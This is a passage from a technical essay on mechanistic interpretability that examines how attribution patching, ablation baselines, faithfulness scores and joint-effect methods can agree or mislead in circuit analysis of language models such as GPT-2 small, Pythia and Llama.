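$$s_{\text{AtP}} = \lVert\delta\rVert\, r_{\text{AtP}}, \qquad s_{\text{patch}} = \lVert\delta\rVert\, r_{\text{patch}}$$

The rates are how much the metric falls per unit of distance from $a$ towards $b$. AtP uses the rate at $a$, and patching uses the average rate between $a$ and $b$. If a head's output is the same on both prompts, $\delta$ is zero and so are both scores, whatever the head does. Otherwise, both scores tend to grow with the length of $\delta$.

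This can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose that the two rates are unrelated to each other and to the length. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two scores' sizes is

$$\frac{V_{\text{length}}}{V_{\text{length}} + V_{\text{rate}}}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the logarithm, assumed equal for the two rates. If the log-length has a standard deviation of 1 and the log-rates of 0.5, the correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

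The invented heads below show how to check for this.

| Head | Length of δ | AtP | Patching | AtP per unit | Patching per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| B | 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| C | 2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| D | 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

AtP and patching rank the heads identically, and for heads A to D their scores correlate at 0.98. When both sets of scores are divided by length, the rank correlation for those four heads is zero. Both methods correctly rank head A as the most important for this pair of prompts. But the lengths alone give the same ranking, so the match between AtP and patching is no evidence that AtP's gradient is informative. In a real model, a researcher should leave out heads with a very small $\delta$ before dividing, because their rates are mostly noise.

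Methods that share an activation difference can still disagree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares two methods that multiply the same activation difference by different signals. One uses averaged gradients. The other, relevance patching, uses a signal that divides the output among earlier layers while keeping the total constant. The two methods' component scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while the gradient method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. This is a bad result by Campbell and Fiske's rules, because the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

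The more serious danger is that both methods overlook the same component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. When the contrasting prompts contained three unrelated names, head L5H5 ranked second. L5H5 is one of the published circuit's four induction heads, which help detect that a name has occurred before. When the contrasting prompts only swapped the two names, all four induction heads fell out of the top 26.

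A likely reason is that the swapped prompt still repeats a name in the same place, so heads that detect the repetition behave much the same on both prompts. AtP would probably rank them low too, since it uses the same small $\delta$. A researcher who used only swapped names could find that AtP and patching agree very closely and conclude that these heads hardly matter.

### Baselines the model never meets

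An ablated component can also look important because the replacement value disrupts later layers. Suppose a head's output $a$ is a single number that always lies between 4 and 6, whichever name is right. A later neuron computes $\max(0,\ 3 - a)$ and lowers the logit difference by 2 for every unit of its output. On normal prompts the neuron outputs 0. Zero ablation makes it output 3, so the logit difference falls by 6 and the head gets a score of 6. Mean ablation replaces $a$ with 5, which leaves the neuron's output at 0, so the head gets a score of 0.

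Integrated gradients on this head with a zero baseline must match ablation, so it would also give 6. The two methods would then agree that the head is crucial for choosing between the names, even though it carries no information about them. The model does rely on the head's output being nonzero, but only in the way it would rely on any constant.

Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. In deletion, the model loses information it was using about the prompt. In spoofing, the replacement adds false information. This either makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or conflicts with the other components in a way that never happened in training. A researcher who wants to know what a component contributes is usually interested only in deletion.

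A constant baseline cannot carry any information about the particular prompt, so all constants delete the same amount. If one constant does more damage than another, the excess must be spoofing. Li and Janson also prove that no baseline chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. They scored the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task with six baselines:

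| Baseline | Damage with the optimal constant, as a share of the damage with this baseline (median component) | Rank correlation with the contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over contrasting prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Contrasting prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, spoofing accounted for about 89% of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation. The optimal constant also has a weakness, because researchers fit it to the task. If one answer is right on nine prompts out of ten, the best constant will tend to favour that answer, and a component that only supplies this preference will get a score near zero.

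Using activations from real prompts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric argument for why. Suppose a model's normal activations are pairs of numbers that lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Patching one head has a similar effect, because it combines that head's output on one prompt with the other heads' outputs on another.

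Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention produced activations outside the normal range. They call these activations harmless if later layers ignore them, and "pernicious" if they activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already described a pernicious case in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. A researcher patches a single direction in a layer's activations that is a blend of two others. Activation along the first differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, while activation along the second could affect them but normally hardly varies. Because the patched direction combines the two, the difference along the first changes the activation along the second, and the model's answer changes as if it stored the concept in the patched direction.

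It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which of 1.4 million interventions had depended on them. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two standard measures of how unnatural a patched activation is did worse than chance at identifying the successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway. If anything, those interventions produced activations closer to normal than the others did.

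Liu and Chen also tested the unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test on subject-verb agreement. For that test, however, they had optimised the intervention to change the answer and barred it from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Ordinary ablation is not optimised in this way. All these figures may be too low, because the test is unreliable for pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

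### How the baseline changes a circuit's grade

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. If the remaining circuit still produces most of the metric, they call it faithful:

$$F = 100 \times \frac{M(\text{circuit alone})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their indirect-object circuit, using mean ablation on whole heads at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable settings, trying resampling instead of means, connections between heads instead of whole heads, and all positions instead of specific ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one. Resampling gave lower scores than the mean, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. The setting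 closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, which used specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

Faithfulness also rose with the number of prompts averaged, and about four were enough to reproduce the 87%. In *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller and colleagues suggest that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers. This would be a form of spoofing and would make a small-sample mean behave partly like resampling.

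The faithfulness score also depended on whether the results were averaged across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 98%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

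Li and Janson's results show that the baseline can also determine whether a circuit looks well chosen. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit they found with as many connections as Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit had 29% less error. Under the other baselines, automatically found circuits had 84% to 85% less error than the hand-built one, even with fewer connections. The hand-built circuit therefore looks nearly as good as possible under optimal ablation but poor under the other baselines. Li and Janson prefer the first result because the circuit came from a careful study of the model, which is a reasonable argument but not an independent check.

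### Mahale's 7,561 claims about one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the baseline along with the researcher's other choices to see how much the explanation changed. The motive was legal, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach their decisions. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would have written an incompatible one.

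The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and took every setting from published code. The grid combined seven search objectives, seven kinds of ablation, four sets of contrasting prompts (for the five kinds of ablation that use them), four metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt formats and five random samples of prompts. One objective crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the threshold rule, and the other 7,561 each produced one circuit.

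A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard claim about where in the model the behaviour happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves. Two combinations picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 73.8%). Nine different claims occurred, so the highest possible figure was about 89%. The most common claim, from 41% of combinations, was that the behaviour happens in early layers and involves many components. The next most common, from 28%, was that it happens in late layers and involves few components.

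The circuits themselves had even less in common. The median pair shared 4% of its connections, compared with about 0.3% expected by chance for circuits of the median size (200 connections out of 32,491).

Fixing any one choice reduced the disagreement between claims only a little. Claims still differed in 59.4% of pairs when the metric was fixed and in 70.1% when the kind of ablation was fixed. The baseline had a much larger effect on circuit size. The kind of ablation and the set of contrasting prompts together accounted for 79% of the variation in log size. Standardising the baseline would therefore make circuits more similar in size but would leave most of the disagreement between claims.

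Much of the 73% also comes from differences in size, because the claim includes size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and reduced the claim to its layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. This figure better measures whether analysts would place the behaviour in the same part of the model.

Mahale also compared the results with random circuits of the same sizes. Over the whole grid, random circuits gave more consistent claims, differing in 67.7% of pairs. But random circuits of 1,000 connections or more touch all 156 heads and MLP layers, so they all produce the same claim. When circuits of equal size were compared, the order reversed, and claims differed in 27.5% of pairs for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. The contrast was clearest from 20 to 200 connections, where claims differed in 34% to 58% of pairs for discovered circuits and 64% to 73% for random ones.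 The searches do find something beyond chance, but not reliably enough for two analysts to expect the same answer.

The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m and set the criteria for success, but had not yet run it. Discarding combinations also skewed the results, because nearly all combinations that used one of the metrics survived, so they make up 52% of the claims instead of 25%.

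### Different circuits, perhaps one computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with few connections in common often do the same thing. They studied five Pythia models on a task in which the model must copy a word from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. To find circuits, they used ACDC, a search algorithm that removes connections one by one as long as the model's prediction barely changes under resample ablation. They ran it three times per model on each of five word samples, four of different frequencies and one mixed, and obtained 75 circuits.

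Circuits for different word frequencies had Jaccard overlaps between 0.37 and 0.76, but repeated searches at the same frequency overlapped only slightly more. The team then took the connections shared by all five conditions and added those found for only one condition. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. As a control, the team trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. The same tests detected that difference, so the earlier result isn't just due to tests that can't detect differences.

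The small remaining advantage for a connection's own frequency depended on the baseline. It was statistically significant under resampling in every model but nearly disappeared under zero ablation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling had probably created it. The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Zero ablation left the three largest models close to chance, where no advantage could be detected. Under mean ablation the advantage wasn't significant, but in those three models it was two to four times larger than under resampling.

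The differing claims would matter less if all of Mahale's circuits were versions of one mechanism. Mahale argues that they aren't, because such circuits should get the same prompts right. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but this was barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015).

This answer is weaker than it looks, because a third of Mahale's circuits have only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits are right about 51% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing between two names. Two circuits that both perform at chance will have a kappa near zero, and neither is evidence of how the model does the task.

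Kappa is also a poor test for circuits that work well, because circuits can share a mechanism and still fail on different prompts. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Their average accuracies were 88% to 96%, so they would have agreed on 79% to 92% if their errors were unrelated. Their kappa may therefore also be close to zero, even though the added connections transfer well between conditions.

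The two studies also selected their circuits differently. The circuits for every Pythia model except the smallest recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, while Mahale accepted whatever circuits the published settings produced. Repeating Mahale's comparison on only the circuits that perform the task well would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### Judging a method by its own baseline

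Although a faithfulness test can be circular, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) concludes that researchers should compare circuits by faithfulness rather than overlap. The team compared AtP on connections with a version that uses integrated gradients. Both methods' circuits shared many components with circuits found by direct interventions, but the AtP circuits were less faithful when the team ablated everything outside them.

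That is good advice for choosing between two approximations. But both methods estimate the effect of replacing a connection's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt. If the faithfulness test makes the same replacement, a high score shows that the estimate works and extends to whole sets of connections. It doesn't show that the contrasting prompt was a good choice. A component that behaves the same way on both prompts is left out of the circuit, and leaving it out doesn't lower the score. Testing on new prompts doesn't help if the researcher constructs them the same way.

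Passing the test is still some evidence, because a method can fail it. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits of equal size in four of the Pythia models. Circuits from ACDC recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while those from integrated gradients recovered only 2% to 15%. However, ACDC did better partly because it decides what to remove by running the same resample ablation that the team then used to grade the circuits.

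Using a different baseline for the final test avoids this circularity. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) selects heads with a method that measures activations relative to a mean, tests them mainly by mean ablation, and then repeats the tests with zero ablation. Removing the selected heads still reduced the model's performance, but faithfulness scores became more erratic. In one Llama model, a comparison group of heads scored high on faithfulness even though removing it reduced performance much less than removing the selected heads.

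A lower score under a new baseline does not by itself refute a circuit, because the new baseline removes different information. The test is more useful if the researcher predicts the change beforehand. For example, a head that supplies something constant should matter under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. A head that detects repeated names should matter much less when the contrasting prompt also repeats a name than when it doesn't.

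## Testing one component at a time

Researchers usually replace one component at a time, whatever baseline they choose. But a model can hold the same information in two places, and then removing either copy alone changes little. DLA, AtP and ablation can all agree on a score of zero for a component that holds one of the copies.

### A pair that single tests cannot find

Suppose two components each output one number, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Both are 1 on the normal run, and the metric is

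$$M = \min(1,\ a_1 + a_2)$$

A single later neuron can make all three methods give a score of 0 to two components that matter together. Suppose the components' activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, are both 1, the neuron outputs $\max(0,\ 1 - a_1 - a_2)$, and the metric is 1 minus that output. Neither component writes in the readout direction, so DLA scores both 0. Setting either activation to zero leaves a sum of 1, which keeps the neuron's output at 0 and the metric at 1, so ablation gives 0. The neuron stays off under any small change, so the gradient is zero and AtP also gives 0. Yet removing both components lowers the metric from 1 to 0.

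Integrated gradients on one component must match ablation, so it also gives 0. If both components instead move together from 0 to their normal values, the metric rises over the first half of the path and stays flat over the second, and each component scores 0.5.

The Shapley value, the game-theory rule mentioned earlier, also gives 0.5. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), which uses it to divide a classifier's performance among attention heads, states it as

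$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[f(P_k^{\pi}\cup\{k\}) - f(P_k^{\pi})\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all orders in which the $m$ components could be added, $P_k^{\pi}$ is the set of components that come before $k$ in that order, and $f$ is the metric when only the components in a given set are present. In the example, whichever component comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5.

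Now let the metric be $a_1 \times a_2$, again with both at 1. Removing either component lowers the metric by 1, and AtP also gives each component a score of 1. Each method's scores add up to 2, but removing both components lowers the metric by only 1.

| Score of each component | min(1, a₁ + a₂) | a₁ × a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| DLA | 0 | 0 |
| AtP | 0 | 1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 1 |
| IG, one component at a time | 0 | 1 |
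| IG, both together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Cost of removing both* | *1* | *1* |

The last two methods find the pair in both cases but cannot distinguish the cases. To do that, a researcher needs the interaction, which is the drop in the metric from removing both components minus the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. The interaction is +1 for the first metric and −1 for the second.

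Patching in the opposite direction also distinguishes the two metrics. If both components start at zero and a researcher restores only one, the first metric rises to 1 and the second stays at 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats the two patterns as logical OR and AND gates. It concludes that when researchers replace normal activations with corrupted ones, methods based on linear estimates find none of the connections in an OR gate, while greedy searches and learned masks find some. When researchers restore normal activations instead, AND gates become the hard case. With two components, each one's Shapley value is the average of its scores from the two directions.

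### Attention that moves to a second copy

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found an OR gate inside the attention mechanism. Suppose a head's softmax gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. If a researcher removes the first position's attention score (its input to the softmax), its weight moves to the second position, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. The output falls to 0 only if the researcher removes both scores, which moves all the weight to the third position.

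The gradient nearly vanishes for the same reason. Let $s_j$ be the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ the rate at which the metric rises with that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score $q_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial q_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Raising one score takes weight away from the other positions, so it helps only if those positions are less useful. Edin and colleagues prove that if $g$ is equal at every position with a weight above some threshold $\epsilon$, the gradient at each of those positions is at most

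$$\epsilon\, s_j \sum_{k:\, s_k \le \epsilon} |g_j - g_k|$$

For example, let the weights be 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and let $g$ be 1, 1 and 0. The gradient for the first score is 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005. Removing that score lowers the output by 0.01, while removing the first two together lowers it by 0.99.

This is worse than the saturated attention described earlier, where one position held nearly all the weight, because patching the key now fails as well as AtP, and the two are likely to agree. DLA doesn't help either, because the components at risk are those that influence a later head's attention, and DLA leaves that influence out.

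Edin and colleagues looked for real cases among the most influential 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two positions each had more than 1% of the attention and their values of $g$ were nearly equal. Every input contained such cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and the data. Removing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The counts depend on the cut-offs, and the team selected cases in which the theory predicts this gap. The experiment therefore confirms that the mechanism operates in real models, but it doesn't measure how much of their behaviour depends on it.

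### The Hydra effect

Later components can also compensate by changing their outputs, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. They had expected a layer's ablation score to be at least as large as its DLA score, because removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it. But when they tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, the ablation score was smaller for most prompts and layers.

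To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all later layers. In their examples, one later attention layer raised the answer's logit more after the ablation, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the answer's logit, lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a layer with a DLA score of 2.0 would have an ablation score of only about 0.6.

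Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, might cause models to develop backup components. McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so something else must be able to cause it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in single heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They defined it as

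$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so that the model did better without the head.

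### Repair by normalisation

Part of this repair needs no other component to respond, because removing a head usually shrinks the divisor in the final normalisation. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ is the divisor on the normal run and $S'$ the divisor after ablation. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the divisor has hidden more than half of the head's effect.

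Rushing and Nanda estimate that, averaged over many layers, normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest. They rightly treat this number as a rough indication. The ratio was so noisy that they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and limiting noisy values this way gives a positive average even when the true effect is zero.

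The share also depends on the metric. If the metric were a logit difference of 3.5 instead of a logit of 15, the same 2% change would restore only 0.06 of the 0.5. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used a logit difference to study true-or-false judgements in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined. They also swapped in activations from an opposite statement, which does not necessarily shorten the final vector.

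### Counterweights and backups

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to neurons that normally counteract a head's output but stop when the head is removed. On over 40% of the tokens they examined in Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons alone made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair as a whole had one clear explanation.

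Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. In their view, nothing switches on when a researcher removes a component. Something that was opposing the component all along simply loses its target. They tested this in four models by finding the one or two neurons that carry about half of the preference for "true" or "false". They moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation ($\lambda = 1$) to their activation on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the correct answer, and fitted a straight line:

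$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component that became active only when the signal disappeared would produce a bent line. Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, with negative slopes. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted two intermediate steps well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B switched from lowering the correct answer's margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9, but only when the team pushed the signal well beyond its normal range.

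This is good evidence that counterweights are common in that task. It is weaker evidence that they explain self-repair in general, since the team chose the 81 units because they write words such as "true" and "wrong". On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the team could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in one model. The researchers worked with Pythia-410M and removed, one by one, ten retrieval heads, which look up information earlier in the prompt. Heads that normally suppress the predicted word did so less with successive removals, and had almost stopped by the tenth, while backup heads contributed more. The researchers then removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads again suppressed less, as expected if they act as counterweights,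 but the backup heads did not compensate. The signal that triggers the backup heads therefore probably reaches them indirectly.

The best-known backups are in the indirect-object circuit, where Wang and colleagues found eight heads that take over when the three name movers are missing. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this takeover in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined.

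### When a comparison of methods reveals the problem

Three invented cases show which kinds of compensation a comparison can reveal. In the first two, the component writes $a = 1$ directly towards the answer.

| Case | DLA | AtP | Zero ablation | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A counterweight writes −0.6*a* | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A backup writes max(0, 0.6 − *a*) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Two components feed min(1, *a*₁ + *a*₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

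Comparing DLA with ablation reveals the repair in the first two cases, because the component's DLA score is much higher than its ablation score. AtP agrees with ablation when the response is proportional, and with DLA when the response starts only beyond a threshold. In the second case, the agreement between AtP and DLA would therefore be misleading, but running the ablation would reveal the problem. A researcher can also check the later component on the normal run, where a counterweight already writes against the answer and a dormant backup is inactive.

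In the third case the scores match, so comparing them gives no warning. The same is true of the backup itself in the second case. Its output on the normal run is 0, so its DLA, AtP and ablation scores are all 0.

Gong and colleagues prove that a model can contain a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component with the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone. Any score computed only from those three quantities must be equal for both, so adding another method of this kind can't separate them.

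Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair rarely ruins a circuit analysis, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest. An important head can therefore lose much of its score and still rank among the most important. This is reasonable for heads that are active on the normal run, but it doesn't cover dormant backups, which have no score to begin with.

Gong and colleagues' remedy is to ablate each candidate twice, once in the normal model and once with a known set of components already removed, and to rank candidates by how much their effect grows. Write $\delta_u$ for the change in the model's output when a researcher ablates candidate $u$, and $\delta_{u|S}$ for the change when the set $S$ is already missing. The difference is exactly the sum of all the interactions that link $u$ to members of $S$:

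$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

Each $I$ is the part of a joint effect that smaller sets don't account for, like the +1 and −1 in the opening examples. With three name movers in $S$, the sum has seven terms, and a researcher gets the total without measuring any term separately.

The team tested how well different scores distinguish the eight backups from the other 133 heads. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

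| Score | When measured | Chance of ranking a backup higher |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on connections | Normal model | 0.58 |
| Single ablation | Normal model | 0.60 |
| AtP | Normal model | 0.65 |
| AtP with GradDrop | Normal model | 0.67 |
| AtP-based score, change | Before and after removal | 0.94 |
| Ablation, change | Before and after removal | 0.94 |
| DLA, change | Before and after removal | 0.97 |

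Four methods applied to the normal model all do badly, while three different methods do well when the researcher compares their results before and after removing the name movers. Changing the state of the model helps, and the choice of method makes little difference. The DLA result is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups in much the same way. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

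The method works less well outside this well-studied circuit. In eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of circuit, its ranking of heads agreed with a separate measure of repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### GIM and the choice of target

When two redundant components each get a score of zero, the scores are not obviously wrong. Edin and colleagues compare the problem to a firing squad in which two soldiers each fire a fatal shot. Stopping only one of them wouldn't save the prisoner, yet it seems absurd to conclude that neither was responsible.

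They designed their method, GIM (for "gradient interaction modifications"), to estimate what happens when interacting parts change together. It works like AtP but changes the backward pass in three places:

1. It flattens the attention weights before computing the softmax gradient. In the example with weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, this raises the third weight to 0.066, so the gradient no longer almost vanishes.
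2. It holds the divisor in each normalisation step fixed, as DLA does for the last one. This removes the repair that comes from normalisation.
3. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

The third change corrects a form of double counting. Suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate of the drop is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, twice the actual drop. Comparing AtP with ablation would reveal this error, but not the double counting in $a_1 \times a_2$, where the factors come from two separate components and the methods agree.

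Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark keeps a circuit's highest-scoring connections, ablates the rest, and averages faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out connections that lower the metric. GIM averaged 2.13 over eleven model-task combinations, compared with 1.56 for the better version of integrated gradients, 0.93 for AtP and 0.27 for random scores.

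Zhang and Wang reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used the effect of patching one head at a time as the ground truth, and GIM had larger errors than AtP on the most important heads in 12 of 13 comparisons. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 54.7%, about three times AtP's. GIM also recovered fewer of the top heads in 17 of 18 settings. But on typical heads in Pythia-410M, GIM did better, with a median error of 2.6% against AtP's 4.4%.

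Both results can hold because the two tests measure different things. In the example with min(1, *a*₁ + *a*₂), a method that gives each component 0.5 is off by 0.5 in Zhang and Wang's test, while one that gives each 0 is exactly right. But a circuit built from the zeros would leave out both components, and its metric would fall from 1 to 0. Zhang and Wang describe accuracy on single components and faithfulness of circuits as distinct objectives.

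For three settings, the benchmark also has results from patching each connection exactly, one at a time. Zhang and Wang ran their five-step correction of AtP, which estimates the same single-connection effects, in those settings.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Five-step correction | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
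| Exact single patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

GIM clearly beats exact patching in both Qwen settings, which should not happen if circuits depend only on accurate single effects. In GPT-2 small, however, better estimates of single effects bring as much improvement as GIM. The five-step correction also beats exact patching in both Qwen settings, even though it only approximates it. Either the two teams' procedures differ in some way, or the benchmark results depend on something besides accurate single or joint effects. On the benchmark's other main measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM only matches integrated gradients.

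It is also unclear how much of GIM's success comes from handling attention self-repair. Edin and colleagues removed each of GIM's three changes in turn on a related task, scoring the words in a prompt. For yes-or-no questions, they deleted the top-scoring words and measured how much the output changed. Removing the softmax change altered this result by at most 0.06 in any of five models, while removing the halving lowered it by 0.24 to 0.50. The benchmark result is therefore better evidence for the halving than for the account of attention self-repair that motivated the method.

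The halving may also explain some of GIM's errors in Zhang and Wang's test. If a head affects the query but not the key, there is no double counting to correct, so GIM halves an accurate estimate. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse in such cases. They also call it naive to assume, as GIM does, that a change to one component always affects all the attention scores that could interact.

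They conclude that the right target depends on the question, which seems correct. Someone who plans to change a single head needs to know what that change will do, and patching the head alone measures that by definition. Someone who claims to have listed all the components behind a behaviour needs to measure joint effects, because a component that does nothing alone may still belong on the list. A Shapley value doesn't directly measure either one, and a component with a score of 0.5 may or may not be one that the model can do without.

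### What joint tests cost

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Testing every pair is feasible there. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and more than half a million pairs, and both models have far too many possible sets of heads to test them all. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a sample of random orders, but each order for GPT-2 small takes about 144 runs per prompt, so 100 orders take about 14,400.

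Integrated gradients takes much less compute when all the components move together, because the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of components. Moving the heads of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time with 10 points takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task. But when the components move together, each score mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with other components, along one particular path.

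Second derivatives can detect some interactions between pairs, although Zhang and Wang note that the number of terms grows with the square of the number of components. Even computing every term wouldn't reveal the pair in min(1, *a*₁ + *a*₂), because the metric is flat around the normal run and every derivative there is zero.

Gong and colleagues' method needs two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, so testing the 141 heads other than the name movers takes 284 runs. But a researcher has to choose which set of heads to remove first. If neither head in a redundant pair has attracted attention, the researcher would have to try every head as the starting point, which amounts to testing all the pairs.

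## Cases where methods agreed on a wrong answer

Redundancy can make several methods agree that an important component has no effect. Methods can also agree on a finding that is false or empty, and researchers have documented several such cases since 2018. Few of these cases involve DLA, AtP or ablation, so we need a separate argument to establish whether those three could fail in the same way.

### Image explanations that ignored the class

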